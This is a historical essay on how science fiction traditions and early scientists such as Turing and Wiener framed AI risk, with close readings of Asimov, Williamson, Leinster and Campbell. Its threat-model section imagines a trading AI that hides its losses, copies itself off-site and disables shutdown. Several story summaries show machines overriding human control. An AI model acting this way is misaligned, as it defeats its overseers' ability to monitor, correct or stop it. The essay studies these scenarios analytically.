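# How science fiction traditions shaped early ideas of AI risk

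## Three traditions of science fiction, and how influence can be shown

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do serious harm, including human extinction. Scientists have written about it since the 1950s, and fiction writers began earlier. The two groups overlap. Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, was both a computer scientist and a novelist. Several other early writers on the subject grew up on science fiction.

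In its strongest form, one hypothesis about that overlap is that the people who first warned about dangerous AI had read, usually when young, many stories in which a brilliant engineer reasons out how to repair a faulty machine. Following the pattern of those stories, they pictured real AI as a single machine escaping its makers' control, and they looked to better engineering for the remedy. Later science fiction dealt with machines that work correctly for companies and governments but harm everyone else. Under this hypothesis, the early writers on AI risk neglected that danger and would have taken it more seriously had they read different books.

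If this is true, a field that inherits its picture of danger may guard against the wrong thing. Its researchers may spend their careers making a machine obedient while the harm comes from whoever gives the orders. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a polemic against speculation about AI, Grba (2025) argues more broadly that science fiction can make certain concepts standard, whether or not they are valid, and displace alternatives. He objects, for instance, that Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a computer scientist's book on keeping AI under control, assumes that human interests are universal and free of conflict.

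An idea's origin does not determine whether it is right. A fear that began in a pulp magazine may still be well founded, and a critic who dismisses it because of its origin could leave a real danger unaddressed. The hypothesis is a historical one about what the early writers on AI risk noticed, what they missed, and whether their reading explains the difference.

### The three traditions

The Golden Age was a period of American magazine science fiction centred on *Astounding Science-Fiction* and its editor from 1937, John W. Campbell, who had trained in physics. Holmes (2021), in *Golden Age of American Science Fiction*, dates it from 1938 to 1950; many fans end it in 1946, though The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Golden Age of SF* entry finds little reason to stop there. Its leading authors were Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and A. E. van Vogt. According to The Encyclopedia of Science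 Fiction's *Heroes* entry, Campbell pressed his writers for heroes who had engineering skill and were good at solving problems. The entry's archetypes are the staff in George O. Smith's *Venus Equilateral* stories, who constantly write equations on the tablecloths of a bar. Critics call this engineer-hero "the competent man". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Edisonade* entry traces him back to the boy inventors of nineteenth-century dime novels, who were independent, saved the nation with their own machines and took no government pay. The typical villain in this line of science-based fiction fears progress and obstructs it. Raymond, in *Freedom in the Future Tense*, finds that Campbell's circle was insistently individualist and distrusted social engineering. Raymond is a libertarian partisan (he concludes from the history of missile defence that "science fiction saved the world"), but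 he concedes a large exception in Asimov's *Foundation* stories, where experts plan the future of a civilisation.

The New Wave began in Britain at the magazine *New Worlds*, which became its home after Michael Moorcock took over as editor in 1964. In the United States, Harlan Ellison's anthology *Dangerous Visions* (1967) published similar work. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *New Wave* entry, these writers leaned towards psychology and the social sciences, expected disaster from overpopulation, pollution or war, and were cynical about the British and American governments. J. G. Ballard had set the direction in a 1962 manifesto, in which he wrote, "The only truly alien planet is Earth" (quoted in Baker (2008), *The geometry of the space age*). Antiheroes such as Moorcock's Jerry Cornelius replaced the hero. The Golden Age protagonist had, in effect, been a technocrat.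 In the New Wave, according to the encyclopedia's *Villains* entry, the villains were more likely to be the technocrats, who called for growth regardless of what it did to society.

Cyberpunk took its name from a 1983 story by Bruce Bethke and its form from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984). The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cyberpunk* entry describes a world in which global industrial and political blocs exercise control through information networks. The heroes are hackers, rock musicians and other rebels under corporate rule. MIT's *Cyberpunk* page adds that the stories often show technology from the viewpoint of consumers, whereas older science fiction showed it from that of scientists and inventors. The typical villain is a corporation, and Raymond calls the usual setting "corporate feudalism". Bruce Sterling, who edited the movement's defining anthology, *Mirrorshades*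 (1986), wrote in *Preface to Mirrorshades* that traditional institutions "have lost control of the pace of change".

These labels are too loose for the hypothesis. Thomas Disch, whom critics routinely place in the New Wave, denied that it had ever been a meaningful classification. Sterling claimed Heinlein as an ancestor of cyberpunk alongside Ballard and Ellison. Frederik Pohl and Cyril Kornbluth satirised consumer capitalism in *The Space Merchants* in the 1950s, so readers of that decade could already find a company portrayed as the enemy, long before Gibson.

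The machines don't fit the hypothesis any better. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction partly credits Asimov's decent, sometimes saintly robots with a long lull in killer-robot stories, which returned in the cinema of the 1980s. It also lists the AI as a common form of the hidden manipulator in later fiction, with Gibson's *Neuromancer* trilogy as an example. A reader could therefore have picked up the scheming machine from cyberpunk and the safe one from *Astounding*, roughly the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. The Golden Age could more plausibly have supplied the remedy, an expert who understands the device and puts it right. Scott's *‘We Can Be Heroes’* suggests that readers might have remembered this figure because the inventor-heroes of the early pulps let them see themselves as capable of heroism through their control of the machine.

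### Two ways for one machine to fail

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and what could stop it. Computer security specialists use the term when deciding which attackers a system must withstand. Two threat models from debates about AI matter most here. In the rogue superintelligence model, an AI far more capable than people pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the institutional threat model, the harm comes through the companies, states or markets that build the AI, own it or depend on it.

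Suppose an energy company runs an AI that trades electricity, with the goal of maximising profit. In one version of the story, the system grows much more capable than the staff who watch it. It works out that they will shut it down if its positions look too risky, and that it can't earn anything while it is off. So it hides its losses in accounts nobody checks, copies itself to outside servers, and keeps buying. By the time the horrified directors find out, the off switch no longer works. They needed to specify the goal better, or to build a machine that would let people correct it.

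In the other version, the system does what the directors want. It finds that holding back supply on cold evenings multiplies the price. The directors understand this and enjoy the results. They hire lobbyists to keep the regulator away, competitors buy the same software, and some households stop heating their homes. The off switch works, but no one with access to it has a reason to press it. An engineer could make the system more obedient without changing any of this. The remedy would have to come from competition law, a regulator with powers, or voters.

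Framing means deciding what a problem is about, and it determines which of these stories an investigator can find. An investigator will pass the second system as safe if they ask only whether the software obeyed its instructions, and may miss the hidden accounts in the first if they ask only who profits. The two kinds of failure can also combine, as when a company removes a safeguard because its rivals have removed theirs, and the machine then escapes. An author who worries about a rogue machine has therefore not necessarily neglected institutions. They have done so only if companies and states play no serious part in their account, either as a cause of the danger or as a means of stopping it.

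Five questions bring out the threat model in any story or essay:

1. Who builds the machine? It may be a lone inventor, a laboratory, a company or a ministry of defence.
2. What is the source of danger? The machine's own goals are one candidate. Its owner's goals are another, and so is a race between owners who would each prefer to go slower.
3. How fast does it come? A catastrophe that takes an afternoon leaves no time for legislation, so an author's assumption about speed can rule out political remedies before anyone has discussed them.
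4. What goes wrong? This is the failure itself: a machine misreads an order, or carries out a wicked one, or people come to depend on it until they cannot do without it.
5. Who can fix it? An engineer, a court, a government, a popular revolt, or nobody.

The answers may not agree. A story can have a company build its robot and still place the whole danger in the robot's wiring, which makes the company incidental. For the hypothesis about engineers, the most informative answer is usually the one about who can fix the problem.

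### Grades of evidence

It is much easier to show that a text shares a threat model with a story than to show that the text took it from the story. The literary scholar Sarah Dillon has looked for this kind of influence among working scientists. In *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (2022), she remarks that claims of direct influence are very rare, and that many of them turn out to be apocryphal or less clear-cut than they seem. Her example is Arthur C. Clarke's "invention" of the communications satellite, which is often cited as fiction turning into fact. Clarke proposed the satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story. It is therefore sensible to treat influence as unproven until a document or a witness supports it.

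A resemblance between a story and an argument is the weakest evidence of influence. Resemblances are easy to find, since any two accounts of a disobedient machine will share some features, and they do not show which work influenced the other, because novelists also read scientists. Dates cannot establish that a story influenced an essay, though they can rule it out when the essay came first.

Membership of a shared circle is somewhat better evidence of influence. If someone who warned about AI belonged to the same club, magazine readership or mailing list as the fiction writers, they could have encountered the writers' ideas there. That can make a resemblance worth pursuing, but people also join circles because they already agree with the members.

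A citation of fiction is still stronger evidence, because it proves that the author knew the story and had it in mind while writing, though not that the author learned anything from it. Dillon found that AI researchers bring up well-known stories when they address the public, sometimes to illustrate a point and sometimes to resist the story by explaining why the science is nothing like it.

The strongest evidence of influence is a person's own testimony that a story changed their mind, but strong evidence does not mean the effect was large. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying to design a version of the space elevator from Clarke's fiction. The influence is clear, but the attempt failed. A network researcher in Dillon's study recalled that *Neuromancer* influenced his team's work, but he said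 it gave them no research ideas and instead made them think about a cooler interface.

The hypothesis is also hard to test because half of it concerns an omission. People can testify that Asimov made them want to build robots, but hardly anyone can testify that he stopped them thinking about monopolies. An author may leave out corporations because of an engineering education, a source of funding, or a considered judgment that the rogue machine is the greater danger. The best available test is comparison. If people who cared little for magazine science fiction also imagined a lone runaway machine, the stories were not necessary to that picture. If readers steeped in cyberpunk imagined it too, wider reading was not enough to prevent it. The strongest support for the hypothesis would come from authors with similar training and politics who read different fiction and feared different things.

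### Two traps

Politics and training come into that comparison because a story and a warning may look alike when both have a common cause. Tales of made servants who turn on their makers are centuries older than *Astounding*, and the Cold War gave both novelists and mathematicians a daily example of a technology that could end civilisation through one mistake. Politics can also be a common cause. Raymond reports that many founders of the US Libertarian Party, which dates from 1971, were science fiction fans, and that its platform read like a radicalised version of the politics implicit in Campbell's magazine. He takes this as evidence that the fiction shaped the party. He may be right, but an existing distrust of governments could also have led someone to enjoy Heinlein, join the party, and later prefer a programmer's solution to a regulator's.

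People's later recollections of what influenced them can also mislead. Fans joke that the golden age of science fiction is twelve, a line The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits to Peter Graham. Interviewers tend to ask about that childhood reading decades later, when the person has become known for a particular view and has told the story of how they reached it many times. People tend to remember such stories as neater than they were, without necessarily lying. Raymond notes that Brian Aldiss retroactively counted his *Hothouse* stories of 1961 as part of the New Wave, and that several novelists came to regard their earlier books as libertarian arguments once a libertarian movement existed. If authors can revise what they meant by a book they wrote, readers can certainly revise how it influenced them. A letter, mailing-list post or essay from the time is therefore better evidence than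 a later interview, even when the interview is more explicit.

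## Robots and engineers in Campbell's magazine, 1932 to 1950

*Astounding* is the best evidence from the time of what Golden Age readers took in, and its editor, John W. Campbell, decided what went into it. Campbell had wanted to be an inventor or a scientist. He sold his first stories as a teenager and made his name with galactic war adventures. He became editor at 27 and wrote almost no fiction afterwards. He held the post until his death in 1971, and during that time he sent a letter to the young Vernor Vinge.

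### The editor and his competent men

Campbell handed his writers entire plots and used the pulps as a laboratory for ideas, according to Lit Hub's *The Man Who Made Science Fiction What It Is Today*, an extract from Alec Nevala-Lee's 2018 group biography *Astounding*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Campbell, John W, Jr* entry notes that Robert Heinlein based his novel *Sixth Column* on a novella that Campbell had written and never published. Campbell also gave Asimov the premise of his most famous story, "Nightfall", according to The American Spectator's *The Astounding Era*, a review of Nevala-Lee's book. The engineer-hero therefore owes as much to Campbell's editorial programme as to the tastes of a generation.

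Campbell expected technical change to keep accelerating and wanted fiction to prepare people for it. According to Lit Hub, he ultimately wanted to turn his writers and readers into a new kind of human being. The competent man would come first and lead to the superman. Most earlier magazine stories had dealt with physics and engineering, but the rise of the Nazis made Campbell wonder whether the study of civilisation could become a science too. He and Asimov worked out psychohistory, the fictional science of the *Foundation* stories, which can predict events thousands of years ahead. Campbell hoped for a similar revolution in psychology.

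Campbell thought of society as one more mechanism, which a good enough expert could learn to predict and adjust. A reader who absorbed this attitude might think a great deal about civilisation but see its conflicts as faults to be fixed. Such a reader might have little interest in courts, elections or trade unions, which exist because people want different things.

After Hiroshima, Campbell believed that humanity's survival depended on the change he wanted, and he tried to bring it about outside fiction. He worked with L. Ron Hubbard, one of his regular authors, who had devised a therapy called dianetics. Hubbard boasted that it could control human thought and even cure cancer. Campbell let Hubbard experiment on him with drugs meant to bring back memories from as far back as birth. He hailed dianetics in *Astounding* in 1949, ran a very long article by Hubbard in May 1950, and began seeing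 patients himself. According to The American Spectator, he also argued that only people the therapy had made "clear", meaning free of harmful memories, should have equal rights, and that the next American president should be one of them. He converted few of his writers, and Asimov thought dianetics was gibberish. Campbell later broke with Hubbard, whose organisation became the Church of Scientology, and moved on to dowsing, astrology and psychic powers.

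Dianetics was Campbell's worst idea and came at the end of the period, so it would be unfair to judge the magazine by it. But it was also his most determined attempt to change the real world, and it was a technique for improving individuals. Its only political aim was to give power to the people it had improved.

### Engineers in government

The belief that technical people should govern had entered science fiction before Campbell became an editor. Hugo Gernsback, who founded *Amazing Stories*, the magazine that launched the genre, also founded the short-lived *Technocracy Review*. Technocracy was a political movement that took off in the United States during the Great Depression. Its supporters wanted engineers to take charge of industry and proposed a currency based on energy. In his Programmable Mutter essay *We need to escape the Gernsback Continuum*, the political scientist Henry Farrell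 quotes an article from the *Review*'s first issue in which a personified Technocracy, holding a slide rule, lectures the public: "You babbling fools know not this industrial machine you quarrel over." The article's writer called the tone pompous, so Gernsback's readers encountered the doctrine along with some mockery of it.

Farrell dates the fusion of science fiction and technocracy to these years, and J. G. Ballard later attacked the confidence it gave the genre. The link between the two groups is real, but their common publisher proves only that they moved in the same circle.

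*Transhumanism* (2017), Andrew Pilsch's history of the idea that technology will push humanity into a new stage of evolution, draws on the cultural critic Andrew Ross's kinder reading of Gernsback's magazines. Ross calls their politics "critical technocracy". The magazines popularised science through the figure of the citizen-inventor and offered an idea of progress that differed from that of corporations such as General Motors. General Motors prevailed, and its Futurama exhibit at the New York World's Fair showed the public a future of the company's own design. In Pilsch's account, this defeat and the example of a technically advanced Nazi Germany persuaded writers that better inventions would not be enough, because human beings were themselves the obstacle. If he is right, corporate power was one of the genre's concerns in the early 1930s, and writers turned away from it at about the time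 the Golden Age began.

### Readers who took it personally

Many of the new stories were about people with superior minds, a fashion Pilsch calls the Superman Boom. Its model was A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, serialised in *Astounding*. In it, Jommy Cross, a telepathic boy from a persecuted race, hides among ordinary humans, builds weapons they can't match, and searches for others of his kind. Readers who felt clever and out of place recognised his situation, and "fans are slans" became a slogan.

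Like Heinlein, Van Vogt became interested in General Semantics, Alfred Korzybski's system for training people to notice how words shape their thinking. The phrase "the map is not the territory" comes from this system. Van Vogt wrote a novel based on General Semantics, *The World of Null-A*, and then joined Hubbard's organisation. Pilsch says he was its first treasurer, but The American Spectator says Campbell was.

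In 1943 the science fiction fans Al and Abby Lu Ashley and two friends set up house together in Battle Creek, Michigan, and called the place the Slan Shack. That June, in their amateur magazine *En Garde*, the Ashleys proposed Slan Center, a city block where fans would live, with a library, a publishing office and perhaps its own electric plant. They thought the land would cost three to five thousand dollars. Al Ashley believed that the average fan was intellectually superior to the average man. Claude Degler, who hitchhiked around the country organising fan clubs, went further and declared that he and his followers were "actual mutations of the species". He offered them a camp in the Ozarks where, in the words of the fan historian Harry Warner, they would "make love and rise above humanity". Raymond Palmer, by then the editor of *Amazing Stories*, thought this resembled Nazism and threatened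 to shut fans out of his letter columns. Fandom disowned Degler, and the plans for Slan Center collapsed.

The fanzines of 1943 show that fiction changed how some readers saw themselves, but it is easy to overstate their significance. Dal Coger, who helped conceive Slan Center, recalled that nobody seriously believed fans were mutants, and a wartime housing shortage gave people an ordinary reason to share a house. Fans also held different political views. Donald Wollheim, a leading organiser of the 1930s, had wanted fandom to affiliate with the American Communist Party.

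The critic Brian Attebery regards the superman story as the opposite of a utopia. He argues that in utopian fiction a society improves through its schools, governments and families, while Campbell's superman develops alone and returns as the leader. Pilsch replies that the slans have to organise, and that the fans' schemes were attempts at community. Both men have a point, but Slan Center was to be a community of the gifted, and the Ashleys looked forward to a day when everyone else would have to deal with it.

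### The Three Laws as a mechanism

The best-known product of Campbell's office is a set of rules for robots. Asimov persistently credited Campbell with at least a share in formulating them, and dedicated his collection *I, Robot* (1950) to Campbell, "who godfathered the robots". According to Roger Clarke, a writer on information technology, the two men worked out the rules in 1940. Clarke also quotes Asimov on what was new in his stories: "My robots were machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers." Frankenstein's creature is a punishment for its maker's pride, but an engineered machine has a specification, and if it misbehaves someone can look for the mistake.

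Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the others. In *Runaround* (1942), where all three first appeared in print, each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, like a voltage, and its strength varies with the circumstances. The whole plot depends on this variation, although people usually read the laws as a strict ranking in which a higher law always overrides a lower one.

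Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have come to Mercury to see whether a disused mining station can reopen. The photocell banks that protect them from the sun are failing, and the men need selenium for repairs. Donovan sends their one modern robot, Speedy, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned, and Donovan's radio fixes show that the robot has circled the pool four times in two hours. The men can't fetch him on foot, because their suits withstand direct sunlight for only about twenty minutes. When they get close enough to call to him, he recites Gilbert and Sullivan and runs away.

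Powell reasons that the Second Law pulls Speedy towards the pool only weakly, because Donovan gave the order casually. The Third Law is unusually strong in this model, because Speedy cost as much as a battleship and his makers wanted him to protect himself. The pool is dangerous to him because volcanic carbon monoxide there attacks iron, and he is mostly iron.

Asimov gives no formula, but his description can be written as one. Let *a* be the strength of the order, *c(r)* the concentration of gas at a distance *r* from the pool, and *b* the weight that Speedy's makers gave to self-preservation. Speedy advances while *a* is greater than *b·c(r)* and retreats while it is smaller. Since the gas thickens towards the pool, he retreats whenever he steps inside the distance where the two are equal and advances whenever he steps outside it. Nothing stops him from moving sideways, so he circles. A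 firmly given order would have raised *a* above the maximum of *b·c(r)*, and he would have walked straight to the pool.

Donovan's first remedy is to have the station's old robots throw jars of oxalic acid behind Speedy, where the heat breaks it down into more carbon monoxide. Speedy comes towards the men, but the gas drifts away and he returns to his circle. They have increased *c(r)*, which moves the point of balance without removing it. Powell realises that only the First Law is strong enough to override both rules. He walks into the sunlight until he can no longer get back by himself, and calls for help. His old robot, which has orders never to move without a rider, starts towards him and ignores his command to stop. Then Speedy recovers from his confusion and carries Powell to safety. Donovan sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and he returns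 in about forty-two minutes.

The danger in this story comes from a fault in the robot's specification. Two reasonable settings, chosen separately, cancel each other out in conditions nobody foresaw. Nobody intends harm, and Powell says afterwards that the robot was not at fault. Early on he says, "Once we find out what's wrong with him, we can fix it". Donovan's attempt at a fix fails and Powell nearly dies making his, but deduction by a trained man is enough to solve the problem. Vanderbilt University Libraries' *Runaround* page still commends the story for portraying engineers as essential problem solvers. Later writers on AI safety would argue at length against the Laws as a design, but the story's approach, in which an expert looks for the flaw in the machine's goals, is separate from the Laws and could outlast them.

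In *Runaround*, United States Robots and Mechanical Men set the robot Speedy's self-preservation high to protect an expensive asset, and two of its field testers, Powell and Donovan, almost die as a result. The old robots refuse to move without a rider because their makers were lobbying unsuccessfully against a threatened ban on robots on Earth and wanted to look safe. Asimov gives each of these causes only a sentence or two and resolves the plot without them. Powell and Donovan never blame their employer for Speedy's setting.

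### Trouble from machines that work

Four other stories from the same tradition as *Runaround*, three of which Campbell bought for *Astounding*, describe a different source of danger. The case against the Golden Age would be strong if *Runaround* were typical.

Campbell wrote the earliest of these stories, *The Last Evolution* (1932), which appeared in *Amazing Stories* five years before he became an editor. By the year 2500 machines do all the work, and the human population has fallen from nearly ten billion to two million, most of them "quite useless" and busy with games. Invaders from another star arrive with a beam that kills all living things but leaves machinery untouched. To save their makers, the machines pool their knowledge in a new brain, F-1, which takes a day to build. F-1 designs its successor, F-2, and wrecks its own generators in making it. F-2 decides that the older type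 is not worth repairing and dissolves it. F-2 then tries to create a mind of pure energy. The first such mind tells F-2 that it can exist alone, and attacks. F-2 destroys it and makes a second, which drives the invaders away, but too late to save the human race.

This rapid chain of machines designing better machines is close to an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. A true rogue superintelligence appears for a few lines, but the machines are mostly loyal to the end. The problem is that people have handed over every useful activity, including their own defence, and can only watch the war on screens. One of the last two men alive concludes that humanity was always a parasite and that its heirs are an improvement, and nobody in the story argues against him.

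Murray Leinster's *A Logic Named Joe* (1946) is a comedy about something much like the internet. Every home has a "logic", a screen with keys, connected to "tanks" that hold all recorded facts and carry the country's calls, broadcasts and business records. A small manufacturing accident gives one logic, Joe, the ability to plan. Joe wants to do his job well, so he bypasses the censor circuits and has every logic in town offer to tell people how to do whatever they want. One man learns how to sober up instantly and makes a fortune from it. Others ask how to poison a wife, forge money or rob a bank, and get equally effective answers. A group called the Superior Men starts asking about weapons. Logics also reveal anyone's debts and arrests to any neighbour who types the name.

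Leinster's narrator, a maintenance man, points out that Joe is not one of those ambitious robots that decide to replace the human race. That threat was evidently familiar enough by 1946 to joke about. Joe works perfectly and wishes only to be useful. The harm comes from the conflicting wishes of his users, or, as the narrator puts it, from "too many answers being given to too many questions". When the narrator begs a technician to shut down the tank, the technician replies that every office has depended on it for years and that "Logics *are* civilization!" The Computer History Museum connects the story with our dependence on our tools and the fear of losing control of them. Yet the ending returns to the engineer-hero, here a repairman. The narrator asks a public logic where the odd machine is, gets a truthful answer, swaps Joe for a normal model and locks the machine in his cellar. The story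 doesn't hold the Logics Company responsible for putting all this information in one place with so little protection.

In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), nobody can turn the machines off. Underhill sells clumsy household robots in a small town. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands* summary, a new shop opens selling sleek black humanoids, and the next day one of them walks in and presses him to liquidate his business. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey and Guard Men from Harm". They follow it without malice or exception, so that anything "dangerous, exciting, or new", in the words of Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, becomes forbidden. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be their inventor, a brilliant man who ought to be able to correct the specification. His attempt fails, and the humanoids operate on his brain to make him happy.

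Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, uses Williamson's story to illustrate how science fiction authors answer one another. Williamson was most likely answering Asimov, since the humanoids take to an extreme the rule that a robot must not let people come to harm. Williamson himself cited the atomic bombings and his worry that inventions made "with the best intentions might have disastrous consequences in the long run". Stoddard was writing for the Libertarian Futurist Society, which gave the story an award in 2018 as a work about freedom. Readers who distrust governments have readily seen one in the humanoids. The takeover also begins as ordinary business, when the humanoids offer a better product and their competitor goes under, but no human owner profits from it.

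In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, four great computers called the Machines manage the world economy, and there is no unemployment, overproduction or war. Then small errors appear, and Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, wants to know why. He can't check the Machines, because earlier machines designed them and no human can follow the calculations. When he asks them, they reply that "The matter admits of no explanation" (Shmoop, *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*). Byerley suspects sabotage because the losses involve people from the Society for Humanity, a movement opposed to the Machines.

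Susan Calvin, the leading expert on robot minds, has a different explanation. She says the Machines apply the First Law to humanity as a whole. They have concluded that humanity needs them, so they are quietly moving their opponents out of positions of influence while doing as little damage as they can. The trouble in *Runaround* came from an accidental conflict between the Laws, but here the First Law works, and as a result people no longer run the world. The economy had become too hard for them to manage, and, as the fan site Asimov Reviews puts it, they had handed it over long ago. This disturbs Byerley but not Calvin, who expects the Machines to do better than people ever did. Deseret News (2026) compared the story with software that now screens job applicants and raises rents. Asimov left out this kind of use, since his Machines do not work for landlords.

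The five questions make it easier to compare these stories with *Runaround*.

| Story | Who builds it? | Source of danger | How fast? | What goes wrong? | Who can fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, *Runaround* | A robot company | Two rules with badly chosen weights | Hours | The robot circles instead of obeying | A field engineer |
| Campbell, *The Last Evolution* | People, then the machines themselves | Invaders, and human dependence on machines | Days, after centuries of idleness | People die out and machines carry on | Nobody in time to save humanity |
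| Leinster, *A Logic Named Joe* | A company, by accident | Unlimited help for anyone who asks | Two days, after years of growing dependence | People turn the answers on one another | A repairman |
| Williamson, *With Folded Hands* | One scientist, then the humanoids | A duty to protect people, with no limit | One town after another | People lose every risk and choice | Nobody, though the inventor tries |
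| Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" | Earlier machines | The machines' own judgment of what is good for humanity | Many years | People can no longer check or overrule them | Nobody, and the expert sees no need |

### How much the tradition left out

These stories clearly depict slow loss of control. In the four later rows, people come to rely on machines that do what they were made for, and discover too late that they can't do without the machines or can't refuse them. A regular reader of *Astounding* could have learned that an obedient machine may be more dangerous than a rebellious one. The lone machine with hostile aims hardly appears in this fiction, although the hypothesis is that the idea came from it.

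Four stories in eighteen years are a small sample, and people still discuss them partly because they stand out. They prove that these ideas were available to readers, but only a count across the magazine's whole run could show how often readers met them. Campbell bought three of the four, so he did not require stories to be optimistic about machines.

The stories are weaker on institutions. Companies appear in almost every one, building the robots, choosing the settings and driving rivals out of business. Yet no company or government in these five stories deliberately uses a machine against the public. None resembles the energy firm that holds back supply on cold evenings because its directors want the high price. The stories also scarcely treat political opposition as a remedy. The robot makers' fight against a ban is a joke about old equipment, and the Society for Humanity is an obstacle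 that the Machines remove for everyone's good. Even Byerley, who heads a world government, only consults a robot specialist.

If this reading left a gap in anyone's later thinking about AI, it was most likely about who can fix the problem. Powell, Leinster's repairman, Sledge and Calvin are all technical people. The danger passes when they succeed, but if they fail or decide that nothing is wrong, no one else in the story has a plan.

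## The first warnings from scientists, 1950 to 1970

The first scientists to warn about thinking machines had little visible connection with Campbell's magazine. Alan Turing and I. J. Good were British mathematicians who had broken German codes together at Bletchley Park during the war. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at MIT who had worked on how to aim anti-aircraft guns. All three referred to fiction when they wrote about the danger, but the works Turing and Wiener named were a Victorian satire, a Czech play, a horror story and some fairy tales.

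### Turing and *Erewhon*

Turing's source was Samuel Butler, who was farming sheep in New Zealand when he published the essay *Darwin among the Machines* in 1863. Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery, arguing that people breed machines by making each generation more powerful and better able to regulate itself. In time this self-regulation would do for machines what intellect had done for humans, and "we shall find ourselves the inferior race". His remedy was to destroy every machine at once, as the people of a remote country have done in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler was making fun of Darwin at least as much as he was worrying about machines, and his machines never rebel but win because people find them useful and keep improving them. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute devoted to AI risk, put the essay first in his timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk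 & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012).

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) asked listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible and to consider what would follow. He said that once machines began to think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

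In another BBC talk that year, Turing said that even if people kept the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared the danger of machines overtaking us with the possibility that pigs or rats might, which people don't worry about because it would take millions of years. He expected machines to overtake us within the next thousand years, if they did so at all.

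Turing named Butler's *Erewhon* in the talk, and he had already listed its chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. In an account published after his death, his mother wrote that he was particularly fond of the novel in his late teens, and guessed that it might have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. The citations show only that Turing knew the book and found in it a ready-made picture of machines taking over.

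The talk is weak as a threat model because Turing didn't explain why machines would want control or what they would do with it, and he proposed no remedy. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, dismissed the ending as "comic-strip stuff". But Turing had been making similar remarks since 1947, often aimed at a social group. In a lecture that year he divided computer staff into "masters", who planned the work, and "servants", who fed in the cards, and predicted that the machine would replace both. He expected the masters to protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery. So he foresaw that people would fight over computers, but he was thinking of the experts whom the machine would displace, and he didn't seem to sympathize with them.

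### Wiener and the wish that comes true

Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He wrote that people who held this belief had been too quick to laugh at Butler.

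Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The program scored each possible move by factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. It also analyzed past games and adjusted the weight of each factor. After ten to twenty hours of training, it could beat Samuel. Although Samuel had chosen the factors, he could no longer predict the program's strategy, and Wiener concluded that he no longer fully controlled the machine.

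An off switch would not restore that control if the machine worked too fast for people to follow. Wiener compared its operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have healthy muscles but cannot stand because their nerves do not signal where their limbs are. Similarly, an operator may have a working switch but not know when to use it.

The machine's goal could then do great damage. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that decided when to launch nuclear weapons would be far worse. Its designers could not train it on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the scoring rules left out something the country cared about, including its own survival, the machine might achieve a winning score and destroy the country.

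Wiener used stories about magic to explain this failure. In Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to carry water, forgets the words that stop it, and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father uses a talisman to wish for £200. Factory machinery then kills his son, and the company offers the parents £200 in sympathy. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener concluded that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected machines that learn to do the same.

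In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener counted the rule about being careful with three wishes among the truths "we learned" from the fairy tales of childhood. His technical argument comes from feedback rather than from the tales. In feedback, someone compares a result with what they wanted and corrects it along the way. Wiener explained that a person who is part of this loop can turn back before it is too late, but if the loop runs entirely inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, people have to state their whole purpose correctly at the start.

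The trouble in Asimov's *Runaround* also comes from a badly specified goal, but the engineers can watch their robot circle for hours and try a second remedy when the first fails. Wiener's nuclear machine allows no second attempt. He put limited trust in fail-safe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, because engineers can design them only against dangers they have already recognised. He also doubted that anyone could build a perfect servant, writing that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

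### Machines made of people

In 1950, Wiener wrote that an organisation that uses people as cogs and levers is a machine, even though its parts are human. His examples of these "machines of flesh and blood" were bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations. A corporation given the wrong goal may pursue it as literally as the bottle factory does, and its employees may be unable to object.

In the 1954 edition of the book, Wiener called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor". He warned that anyone who competed with it would have to accept a slave's terms, and that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". He expected automatic factories to become established within ten to twenty years, or in less than five if a major war sped up their adoption. The harm he predicted could come from obedient machines,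 because he expected industrialists to install whatever yielded a quick profit and leave the public to deal with the damage, as they had in lumber and mining.

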